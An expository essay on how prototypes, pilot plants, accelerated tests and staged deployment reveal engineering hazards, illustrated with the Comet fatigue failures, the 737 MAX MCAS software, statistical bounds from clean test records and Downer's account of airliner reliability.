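# Prototypes, field tests and staged deployment: how new technologies reveal their hazards, and whether this works for AI-designed ones

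## How trials of new technology reveal hazards

Trials of new technology are the tests, pilot runs and limited releases through which engineers find out how a design can fail or do harm before many people depend on it. Aircraft makers fly prototypes, chemical companies build pilot plants, drug companies give a new compound to a few volunteers, and software companies send an update to a small share of their users first. They do this because even careful analysis on paper does not predict everything a new technology will do. Trials can also miss hazards. The Comet, the first jet airliner to enter service, passed its pressure tests but later broke up in flight from metal fatigue. Researchers now dispute whether trial and error can keep pace with technology that artificial intelligence (AI) designs.

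### Hazards, failure modes and the catalogue

A hazard is a property or behaviour of a technology that can cause harm under some conditions of use. Engineering standards use similar definitions. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of an international standard, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines it as any real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness or damage.

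A failure mode is a particular way a thing can fail, such as a crack starting at a window corner. Many hazards come from failure modes, but some involve no failure. A kitchen knife in good condition is hazardous, and so is a drug that works as intended in one organ but damages another.

Engineers working on a mature technology can draw on a hazard catalogue, the record of known hazards and failure modes for that type of technology. The catalogue is spread across design standards, checklists, test methods and accident reports, and much of it exists because something went wrong. Two standard methods of safety analysis show how much engineers rely on it.

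Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a design. The US military formalised it in 1949, along with a ranking of failures by importance, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. The Department of Defense's 1980 revision, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, gives the steps. Analysts define the system and what counts as a failure of it, then draw diagrams of how its parts depend on one another. They list every failure mode they can identify for each part and interface, and trace its effects on the part, the next level up and the whole system. They grade each failure mode by its worst outcome, from category I (death or loss of the weapon system) to category IV (an unscheduled repair). Finally, they note how an operator would detect the failure and what design change would remove it.

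Listing the failure modes is the difficult step. The Department of Defense supplies a checklist of typical conditions: a part may operate too early, fail to operate on time, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or deliver a degraded one. A last entry covers anything peculiar to the system, which analysts must identify for themselves. To judge which modes are likely, they should ideally use tests of the same equipment under identical conditions of use. Without such tests, they use a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts, or experience with similar items. These sources describe older devices and are incomplete even for familiar parts. *Pitfalls and Precautions When Using Predicted Failure Data for Quantitative Analysis*, a NASA paper on launch vehicles, points out that component data leave out the risks from manufacturing and assembly, which often outweigh the risk from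 the components themselves.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical process industries. A team of roughly four to seven specialists divides the system into parts, states what each part is designed to do, and then applies a fixed set of guide words to it: NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN, with EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER for timing. Suppose a pipe should carry acid into a tank at a steady rate. For REVERSE, the team asks what could push the tank's contents back up the pipe, and what would happen then. The team reasons backward to causes and forward to consequences, whereas FMEA reasons only forward, from a failed part to its effects.

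HAZOP depends less on past failures than FMEA does, since anyone can apply the guide word MORE to a machine that nobody has built. But the team has to answer the question each guide word raises from what its members know. An engineer who has never heard of a material turning brittle in the cold will probably pass over "less temperature" in a few seconds. BSI acknowledges that a study's success depends greatly on the experience of the leader and the team, that the method cannot guarantee to find every hazard, and that it covers only what appears on the design drawings. HAZOP should add to codes of practice based on experience, not replace them.

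### Why a new kind of artifact has a thin catalogue

The dependence on precedent is clearest at the start of a project. The Department of Defense has contractors compile a preliminary hazard list early in development, and tells them to review mishap reports, hazard records, lessons learned and test documents from "similar and legacy systems". *Preliminary Hazard Identification with Mil-Std-882E* (2025), a practitioner's commentary on that task, calls the assumption that such data exist "a key weakness". The assumption is harmless for a new army truck, because there are records from decades of earlier trucks, but it fails for a device with no similar predecessors.

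The liquid-propellant Atlas family, the first American intercontinental missiles, had few precedents, and engineers were still discovering hazards in a later version, the Atlas F, after it entered service. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes how problems at the interfaces between the missile's parts went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the fleet of 71 missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during operational testing, and few launches succeeded. The air force was used to blaming most accidents on pilots, which it could not do with unmanned missiles. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to deficiencies in design, operations and management, and system safety developed as a discipline partly in response.

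Engineers try to buy the same knowledge more cheaply, and they have four main ways of doing it:

- They build a prototype, an early working version for testing before anyone uses the product in earnest.
- In the chemical industry they build a pilot plant, larger than the laboratory apparatus and smaller than the factory, to find problems of scale. Heat escapes from a flask far more easily than from a large vessel.
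- They run an accelerated life test, in which extra heat, load or some other stress makes years of ageing happen in weeks.
- They use staged deployment: they release the product to a small group, area or range of uses, and widen the release only as evidence of safety accumulates.

All four methods differ from ordinary use. Engineers look after a prototype better than customers will look after the product, a pilot plant is smaller than the factory, an accelerated test substitutes added stress for time, and the first users of a staged release may be unusually skilled or patient. How much these differences matter depends on the test's representativeness, or how closely its conditions match real use in the respects that affect failure. Staged deployment comes closest to real use because it produces service experience, the record of how a design has behaved in ordinary use, but it also puts real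 users at risk.

### Twenty-seven problems in two factory machines

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories, and what real use revealed about them that the laboratory had not. Both machines helped to attach integrated circuits to circuit boards. The solder paste profiler scanned a board with a laser to check the size and position of tiny dots of solder paste. The component placer used a robot arm and a camera to set each circuit down with its metal legs on the dots.

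Interviews identified 27 problems that appeared after the machines entered factory use, that staff thought serious enough to repair, and whose cause had since been found. Users or developers had known about five of them beforehand and left them for later, but nobody had expected the other 22.

Factory staff noticed all 22 problems first, and usually reported only that the machine stopped or misbehaved under certain conditions. Engineers then worked back from the symptom to a mismatch between the machine and its surroundings. Von Hippel and Tyre call this "interference finding" and illustrate it with an example from the architect Christopher Alexander. To make a metal face flat, a machinist inks a standard steel block and rubs the face against it. The ink marks the high spots, so the machinist does not need to know in advance where they are. Similarly, putting a machine into a factory brings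 two complicated things into contact, and mismatches between them show up as poor performance.

The placer's camera, for instance, had worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, all of which were green. Some of the factory's other boards were light yellow, and on these the camera could not pick out the metal patterns it used for guidance. The factory staff knew that board colours varied but did not know that this would matter to the developers, who had never thought to ask.

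Every cause was known by the time of the study, so it could examine when the fact that would have prevented each problem first became available.

| When the relevant fact became available | Surprises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During design, but the designers did not know it | 5 | Some boards were yellow |
| During design, and the designers knew it but did not use it | 10 | Solder paste forms firm mounds |
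| After installation, through the machine's users | 5 | Operators needed a quick way to shift coordinates |
| After installation, through other engineers | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards |

There were two reasons why nobody found the problems earlier. In 15 cases the information existed, but the situation was so complex that people missed its relevance. For example, the designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because real solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. The tape was flat, whereas the factory's solder formed mounds, and a component slid sideways if its legs came down on the side of a mound.

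Even more thorough designers could not have listed every relevant fact in advance, because the design determined which facts were relevant, and it kept changing. A circuit board has many properties, including weight, flexibility, chemical composition and electrical behaviour, and its colour became relevant only once the engineers had chosen a camera and lighting that did not work with yellow boards.

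In the other seven cases, the information did not exist before installation. For example, some months after the profiler went into service, engineers working on a different problem made the plastic film on the boards slightly thinner. More laser light then passed through the film and reflected off metal layers inside the board, which made the profiler's measurements unreliable.

von Hippel and Tyre list several ways of catching more problems in advance: a fuller simulation of the factory, systematic searches for possible causes, engineers who have seen similar products fail, subsystems already proven in the field, and designs with wide margins. These help with the 15. For problems that other people create later, they think designers are very unlikely to get the information any other way than through use. Timing differed too: most of the mismatches that were there from the start came to light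 within a month of installation, while requests that grew out of users' own learning came later.

The study is small, covering two machines at one company, and it counts only problems that somebody noticed and explained, so it would miss slow or silent faults. Even so, the mechanism seems likely to be general. In *The Problem-Solving Process*, von Hippel describes trial and error as a cycle of conceiving a solution, building it, running it and analysing the errors. The building step in this cycle calls for a prototype of the intended surroundings as well as of the solution, and the tape was a bad prototype of the factory. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, add that different settings hold different clues about the same problem, which is a reason for developers to examine a failure where it happens.

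### What a clean record supports

Often a trial produces no failures, and then the question is how much comfort to take from that. Suppose a device fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of getting through one use without failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

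(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true probability were higher, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 300 trials without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 1%, and the exact figure is 0.99%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations with no complications.

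Three hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A product with a rate just under that could still fail nearly 10,000 times in a million uses. The Department of Defense generally reserves "improbable" for chances below one in a million, and it would take three million trials without a failure to support that claim from trials alone. Engineers of very safe systems therefore cannot rely on successful trials alone, and also need margins, backups and an understanding of how the system works.

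The rule also bounds the risk of widening a release. After n clean uses, the upper bound on p is 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, the expected number of failures in it is at most about 10n × 3/n, which is 30 regardless of n. If it has only twice as many uses, the bound is about 6. Whether 30 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* gives the formal assumptions behind the 3/n figure: the trials are independent, each has only two possible outcomes, and the probability stays constant. Ageing means the probability does not stay constant. Three hundred flights by one new aircraft are weak evidence about metal fatigue, because the chance of a crack rises with every flight. Shared conditions mean the trials are not independent, so testing 300 green boards reveals no more about the colour problem than testing one. The test must also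 resemble later use, and somebody must recognise a failure when it happens. If any of these conditions is not met, the true risk can be well above 3/n.

### Estimating how much the catalogue leaves out

Once failures occur, they provide information about later ones. The statistician I. J. Good published the relevant formula for a different problem in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). A naturalist catches N animals of various species and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the sample. Good showed that this chance is roughly n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate.

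The same reasoning applies to trials, with failures in place of animals and failure modes in place of species. Suppose a trial has produced 40 failures. Eight failure modes occurred more than once and account for 34 of them, and six others occurred once each. The chance that the next failure will be of a new mode is then about 6/40, or 15%, so the modes already seen account for about 85% of the failures that users are likely to meet.

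The reasoning behind the estimate can be done by hand. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) presents it as setting aside each failure in turn and checking whether it would have been new, given the others. Of the 40 failures in this record, 6 would have been new, because only the six singletons are of a kind that appears nowhere else.

*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests the accuracy of this estimate by drawing 100 whole numbers at random between 1 and 1,000, five times over. Each set of draws contained between 84 and 96 numbers that appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next number would be new ranged from 84% to 96%. The true chance was between 90% and 91% each time. The estimate was never more than seven percentage points out, even though it was made without knowing how many numbers there were to find.

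With only six singletons the estimate is rougher, and Good noted that the method works better when n₁ is large. Chance could have produced three singletons or nine, which would have changed the estimate to 7.5% or 22.5%. The formula also assumes that failures occur independently, but they often cluster. One bad batch of parts can produce twenty identical breakdowns, which inflates N and makes the catalogue look more complete than it is. The surroundings must also stay the same, and the thinner film on the circuit boards shows how easily they change. Most importantly, the estimate covers the frequency of unseen failures but not their severity, so the missing 15% may be only loose screws or may include an explosion.

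For a really new technology, n₁/N starts at or near 100%, because the first failure is always of a new kind and the next few usually are too. It falls as the same faults recur, which gives engineers some evidence that their list of failure types is becoming more complete. Engineers who have seen no failures cannot use the formula and have to rely on the rule of three instead.

### Specification checks and effect checks

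Both calculations count failures that somebody recognised, and which failures people recognise depends on what they were checking for. A specification check tests whether an artifact does what was asked of it, while an effect check examines everything else it does, including effects that nobody thought to specify.

The component placer passed a specification check in the laboratory, where it found the patterns on green boards and put components in the right places, but the check did not cover yellow boards. Written specifications tend to have similar gaps. BSI observes that most documented design intents cover basic functions under normal operating conditions, rarely mention conditions such as severe vibration or voltage surges, and leave out ageing and corrosion, so a HAZOP team has to raise these itself. A system can also do harm while every component works as intended. *A powerful new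 approach to loss prevention* (2026) therefore criticises the tradition of treating accidents as chains of failures, and argues that complex, tightly coupled chemical plants need tools that handle other causes.

A specification check ends when every requirement on a list has been checked. An effect check has no such list, so people approximate one by putting the artifact into realistic surroundings, measuring many things, including some they expect to stay the same, and comparing the results with what happens without the artifact. Factory use did part of this for the placer without a separate test, because a mismatch stopped production and staff complained. When a device slowly poisons a river or weakens a part that nobody inspects, there is no such immediate sign, so someone has to decide in advance to look for these harms.

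### When a trial teaches safely

For a trial to reveal a hazard at an acceptable price, four conditions have to hold.

A trial can reveal a hazard only if the failure occurs during the trial, while someone can notice it. A test lasting weeks will miss faults that take years to develop, and a test of 300 uses will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

The trial must also be representative. The use of tape in place of solder shows how a single convenient substitution can hide a fault completely, even when the people making the substitution know all the relevant facts.

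The failure must be survivable, both for the people near it and for the project. In the factory study, a failure meant stopped machines and annoyed staff, which is close to ideal for learning. The other extreme is an irretrievable failure, after which the people responsible cannot correct the fault and try again. The Atlas F explosions fall in between. They were very costly, but the air force still had missiles left and engineers who could fix them.

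There must also be time to correct the design before wider use. A company that installs a new machine in one factory and waits a month will probably find most of the mismatches that were there from the start. If it equips every factory in the first week, it will find the same mismatches in all of them at once. The Atlas F programme did not allow enough time for correction, since the fleet was already operational when the silos began to blow up.

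Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Extra heat makes slow failures appear during the test, but it may also cause failures that would never happen in ordinary use, or hide ones that would. A small, closely supervised trial limits the damage from a failure, but it is less likely to reveal rare failures and its setting is less realistic. A longer trial is more likely to reveal rare and slow faults, but it delays a product that may be safer than what people use in the meantime.

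## Jet airliners: fatigue tests, test flights and service records

The Comet carried its first paying passengers on 2 May 1952. De Havilland, its British maker, had tested the cabin well beyond what any country's rules required, but in early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, killing 56 people. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes in detail the tests and how they misled the people who ran them.

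### The Comet's cabin tests

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners flew at the time, for its jet engines to be economical. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the aircraft kept its cabin at a higher pressure than the air outside. The working pressure difference, which the engineers called P, was about 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly 50% higher than in other airliners. Every flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once.

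Metal that easily bears a load once can break if the same load is applied and removed thousands of times, a process called fatigue. A small crack starts where the stress is highest and grows a little with each cycle until the remaining metal breaks. By about 1950 aircraft designers were testing wings for fatigue, because gusts bend them constantly. Few thought cabins needed the same tests, since a cabin is pressurized only once per flight.

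British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓P without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P. The company believed that a cabin that withstood 2P undamaged would never fail from fatigue at P, and the Air Registration Board, which assessed British airliners for certification, agreed. Engineers built a 26-foot front section of the cabin with typical windows, hatches and a door. They raised it to pressures between P and 2P about 30 times, and to slightly more than P another 2,000 times.

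Expert opinion on cabins began to shift in 1952, and regulators drafted rules that called for testing them with thousands of pressure cycles. In July 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, de Havilland put the same front section through about 16,000 more cycles. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after a total of about 18,000. The company wanted each Comet to last about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

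On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Board looked for possible causes. They considered fatigue in the wing, where a prototype under test had just cracked, but saw no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 test cycles had ruled out fatigue there. The committee decided that fire was the most likely cause, the company made modifications to cover every cause anyone had suggested, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples after only 900 pressurised flights, killing 21. The fatigue test had reassured de Havilland while the fleet was flying, and it misled the investigators after the first crash.

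### A whole aircraft in a water tank

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a government laboratory, then tested a complete Comet, G-ALYU. Its engineers put the fuselage in a tank and filled both with water. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so a failure in the tank was mild enough for the engineers to find where it began and repair the damage. They pumped extra water into the fuselage to raise the pressure to P, released the pressure and repeated the cycle, while also bending the wings to imitate gusts. About once every thousand simulated flights, they raised the pressure to 1⅓P.

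G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it went into the tank. After another 1,830 cycles there, 3,060 in total, the cabin split open from the corner of a window. The test did not reproduce vibration or the loads of take-off and landing, so Farnborough's head of structures suggested that the same cabin might have lasted only about 2,500 flights in service.

The engineers then repaired the cabin and fixed strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, near the window corners. They used the readings to estimate a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin in normal flight. The skin would break at about 65,000 psi. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, which was compatible with the higher figure because it was an average over two or three inches of metal. But cracks start where stress is highest, so the average was the wrong number for judging fatigue. Searchers later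 recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof from the sea, and experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of a window that housed a radio aerial.

### Why the test section lasted so long

The main puzzle was why the test section had survived six times as many cycles as G-ALYU. The likely answer lies in the early tests to 2P:

1. At P, the stress at a window corner was about 43,000 psi, while most of the skin carried much less.
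2. At 2P, simple doubling would put the corner at 86,000 psi, well above its breaking point. It did not break because the alloy was ductile. Beyond a certain stress it stretched permanently, and the metal around it took up more of the load.
3. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding skin sprang back to its original size. The metal at the corner was now slightly too long for its place, so the skin around it squeezed it.
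4. The next time the pressure rose to P, it had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull the corner apart. The peak tension was therefore much lower than in a cabin that had never been above its working pressure.

Fatigue life rises steeply as stress falls, so this relief could add thousands of cycles. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls the process cold-working. The overload was a sound test of strength, but it left the test section with window corners unlike those of any Comet in service.

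| Fuselage | Highest pressure it had known | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2P | about 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓P | 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | 1⅓P | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | 1⅓P | 900 |

The court considered this at least a partial explanation. The test section also lacked some of a real cabin's windows, and the stiff bulkhead at its end was close enough to the critical windows to change the stresses around them. Chance played a part too, because cabins built to the same drawings can differ by at least nine to one in fatigue life when stresses are high, and nobody can tell from a single specimen whether it is strong or weak. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was typical. But he could not suggest another cause, and the court accepted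 fatigue.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, knew at the time that overloading might have lengthened the test section's life. He reasoned that the effect could not matter because the section had lasted 16,000 cycles, about twenty times the 800 flights of the most used Comet. The court thought this reasonable given what engineers then knew. But the Naples aircraft failed at one-twentieth of the test section's life, so the errors Harper expected the margin to cover used up all of it.

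During the inquiry, the court heard that the Air Registration Board would require at least two airframes of each new prototype for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. By 1956 British rules required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had never been through a strength test. The tests were still not fully realistic. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, reported on another Comet fuselage, tested with pressure cycles but no wing loads. It first failed after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that the simplifications that make a full-scale test practicable tend to make the aircraft's fatigue performance look better than it is. They also found that by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, that part had used up about 90% of its life, so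 inspectors would have had little warning.

Designers responded by relying less on predictions of when a part would break. The Comet had a "safe life", a number of flights after which its operator would repair or replace critical parts. Boeing and others designed their early jets to be "fail-safe", so that other parts could carry the load if one broke, and added features to stop or turn a crack. Modern rules combine the two approaches and require a structure to stay safe with certain kinds of damage until the next inspection is due.

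### What test flights can find

Flight tests come late in the development of an airliner. Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, explains that engineers usually first test many batches of any new material for strength, fatigue and corrosion, then test components, then the whole aircraft on the ground and in the air. Development took four to five years from the decision to build to certification, about a year longer than two decades earlier.

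Test pilots fly the aircraft slower, faster and at steeper angles than airline pilots should ever need to, and shut down engines and other systems to see what happens. Instruments record conditions that can only be estimated in a laboratory. During the Comet investigation, for instance, engineers at Farnborough flew another Comet to measure its skin temperature and study its controls.

Test flights are good at revealing problems that appear as soon as the aircraft enters a certain condition, such as poor handling near a stall, but they often miss faults that are rare or develop slowly. The Comet that crashed near Elba flew 339 hours of tests and training before it carried passengers. At the fleet's typical flight length of about three hours, that is little more than 100 flights, less than a tenth of the number it had made when it broke up.

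### The 737 MAX and the cure for a handling problem

Flight tests of the Boeing 737 MAX found a problem, and the hazard came from the way Boeing fixed it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose was steeply raised, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the nose up further. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

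Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It acted only if both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In slow flight the g-force is normal, and the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing therefore removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A wrong reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS during an ordinary climb after take-off, and if the reading stayed wrong, MCAS could act again each time the pilots countered it.

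The hazard assessment did not keep up with these changes. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, based partly on simulator sessions. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first of two crashes, found that these sessions had never moved the tail by the full 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the tail movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. A failed sensor would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, confusing pilots with several signals at once. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. An international panel of regulators added that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups not in contact with one another,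 so few people there could see what the whole system did.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose pitched up steeply.

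The flight tests of the enlarged MCAS were a specification check, and MCAS passed because it gave the aircraft the handling that the rules required. An effect check would have examined what else the software could do, and a simulator session with one broken sensor would probably have revealed the danger. A design changed to fix a fault found in a trial is partly new, so evidence from before the change no longer fully applies to it.

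### Why no test can show a billion hours

According to Cosgrove, aviation rules require engineers to show that the chance of any failure, or combination of failures, destroying the aircraft is one in a billion or less. In practice, regulators ask that each safety-critical system average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. A single system would have to run continuously for over 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

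Two NASA engineers worked through the mathematics. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a system that should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

If testers run n copies at once and replace any that fail, they can expect to wait μ/n hours for the first failure.

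| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | about 114 years |

The figure of 114,000 years appears twice only because ten copies with a mean time to failure of ten billion hours take as long, on average, to produce a first failure as one copy with a mean of one billion hours. Even these waits are too short for a good estimate of the failure rate, because they end at the first failure, and one failure gives only a rough idea of the rate.

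Testing would still take too long if testers fixed each fault as they found it and extrapolated from the improvement. Butler and Finelli estimated the time needed, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

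Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second in normal use, so testing it at that rate would save almost no time.

Engineers usually address this problem with redundancy. If each of two systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. Tests can support the 1 in 10,000 figure for each system. But programmers who write separate versions of the same software may make the same mistakes, and testers cannot rule this out, because a direct test of the combined system would again take thousands of years.

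Physical parts have the same weakness. Birds fly in flocks, so a jet that loses one engine to a bird is more likely than usual to lose the other. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, uses bird strikes to show that even a simple-looking test depends on many judgements. Engineers run an engine at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed. Each choice affects how well the test represents real flight, and nobody has a complete list of the ways in which the two must be alike. Small doubts of this kind hardly matter to a claim of one failure in a thousand hours, but they can easily undermine a claim of one in a billion.

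### How jetliners became reliable anyway

On this reasoning, nobody should be able to build a jetliner that meets the standard, or know in advance that it will. Yet most modern types have performed as regulators predicted. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, calls this the aviation paradox. He argues that regulators base their predictions on how earlier aircraft performed, not on the tests and models cited as their basis in the official paperwork. They check that the changes in a new design are unlikely to make things worse, and expect it to be about as reliable as its predecessors.

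First, this requires a great deal of service experience. Cosgrove counted about 11,500 commercial jets in service in 1994. If each flew eight hours a day, the fleet would accumulate a billion hours in about thirty years, which is slow but far quicker than any test bench. Airlines also report delays, diversions and mechanical trouble to the manufacturer, so much of the useful information comes from faults that hurt nobody. The manufacturer issues repair instructions, and the FAA can make a repair compulsory if it affects safety.

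The second is a stable design, because old records are little help in judging an aircraft that works differently. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for about seventy years. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical links between pilot and wing with electronic signals, were both expected to save a lot of fuel, but airliner makers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, and by accepting that risk, air forces in effect tested both technologies for the civil industry.

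The third is recursive practice, the historian Edward Constant's term for investigating each failure in detail and changing the design, and sometimes the tests, to match. In 1988, for example, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight, after the aircraft had made 89,680 landings. Investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing fatigue damage and areas where bonded joints had come apart. Manufacturers, airlines and government then revised the industry's assumption that an airliner could fly indefinitely with proper inspection, and new guidelines encouraged operators to replace some parts periodically as well as inspect them.

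These three practices depend on one another. Rare faults appear only after many hours of use, and what engineers learn from them is often so specific that it applies only to similar aircraft. If a manufacturer changes the design too much, part of what it has learned no longer applies.

Downer's account fits the Comet well. The de Havilland engineers used careful methods and went further than the rules required, but they had no service record for a cabin at that pressure. Later jets did better partly because their designers knew what had happened to the Comet. But Downer probably gives design too much credit for the fall in accidents. Cosgrove also points to better weather forecasts, navigation aids, air traffic control and crew training. Downer can reply that crashes caused by technical failure have themselves become extremely rare, but good maintenance and well-trained pilots also stop many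 technical faults from causing accidents.

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s, and in most respects it was. Regulators could learn a great deal about its wings and fuselage from the older aircraft's record, but almost nothing about the MCAS software. In a later essay, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer concedes that no rule can define exactly which changes count as light modifications, so the system depends on the judgement of people at the manufacturer, who have strong financial reasons to call a change small. He wrote the essay after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Ordinary quality control should catch such an error, and he took it as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had weakened. One incident is weak evidence for such a broad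 claim, though he could also cite the two MAX crashes.

### Concorde and nuclear reactors

If reliability comes from a long record with a stable design, an airliner that departs from that design should be less reliable. Downer tests this idea with Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour and needed a new wing shape, special alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service. They flew between 1976 and 2003, and one crashed near Paris in July 2000.

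Concorde crashed only once in 27 years, but it made few flights. Downer puts the total at about 50,000 and concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. A rough calculation supports him. He cites an estimate that someone taking a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight. At that rate, the probability of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would be only about 1 in 200, or 1 in 100 if Concorde actually made twice as many flights.

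However, one accident in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million. It is also unclear how much the novel design was to blame. French investigators traced the start of the accident to a strip of metal that another aircraft had dropped on the runway, which could have burst a tyre on any jet. But Downer points out that Concorde's engines sat in pairs inside shared housings. This arrangement contributed to the disaster, and the rules forbid it on other airliners. The Soviet equivalent, the Tupolev Tu-144, did worse. It crashed twice, counting flights without passengers, and made only 55 passenger flights. These results are what the theory predicts, but two small fleets do not prove it.

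Downer's broader criticism concerns nuclear power. Regulators of reactors and airliners use similar-looking calculations, but reactors lack the record that makes the aviation ones trustworthy. This weakens the argument, made by a manager at a forum on nuclear energy, that engineers who can build safe airliners can build safe reactors. There were about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated fewer than 200 million hours, and the rule of three would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 65 million hours.

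Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use pressurised water as a coolant, some boiling water, some gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders also adapt individual plants to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly said that reactors elsewhere had different designs. Downer observes that if these differences make a meltdown at one plant weak evidence about the others, they also make years of safe operation there weak evidence.

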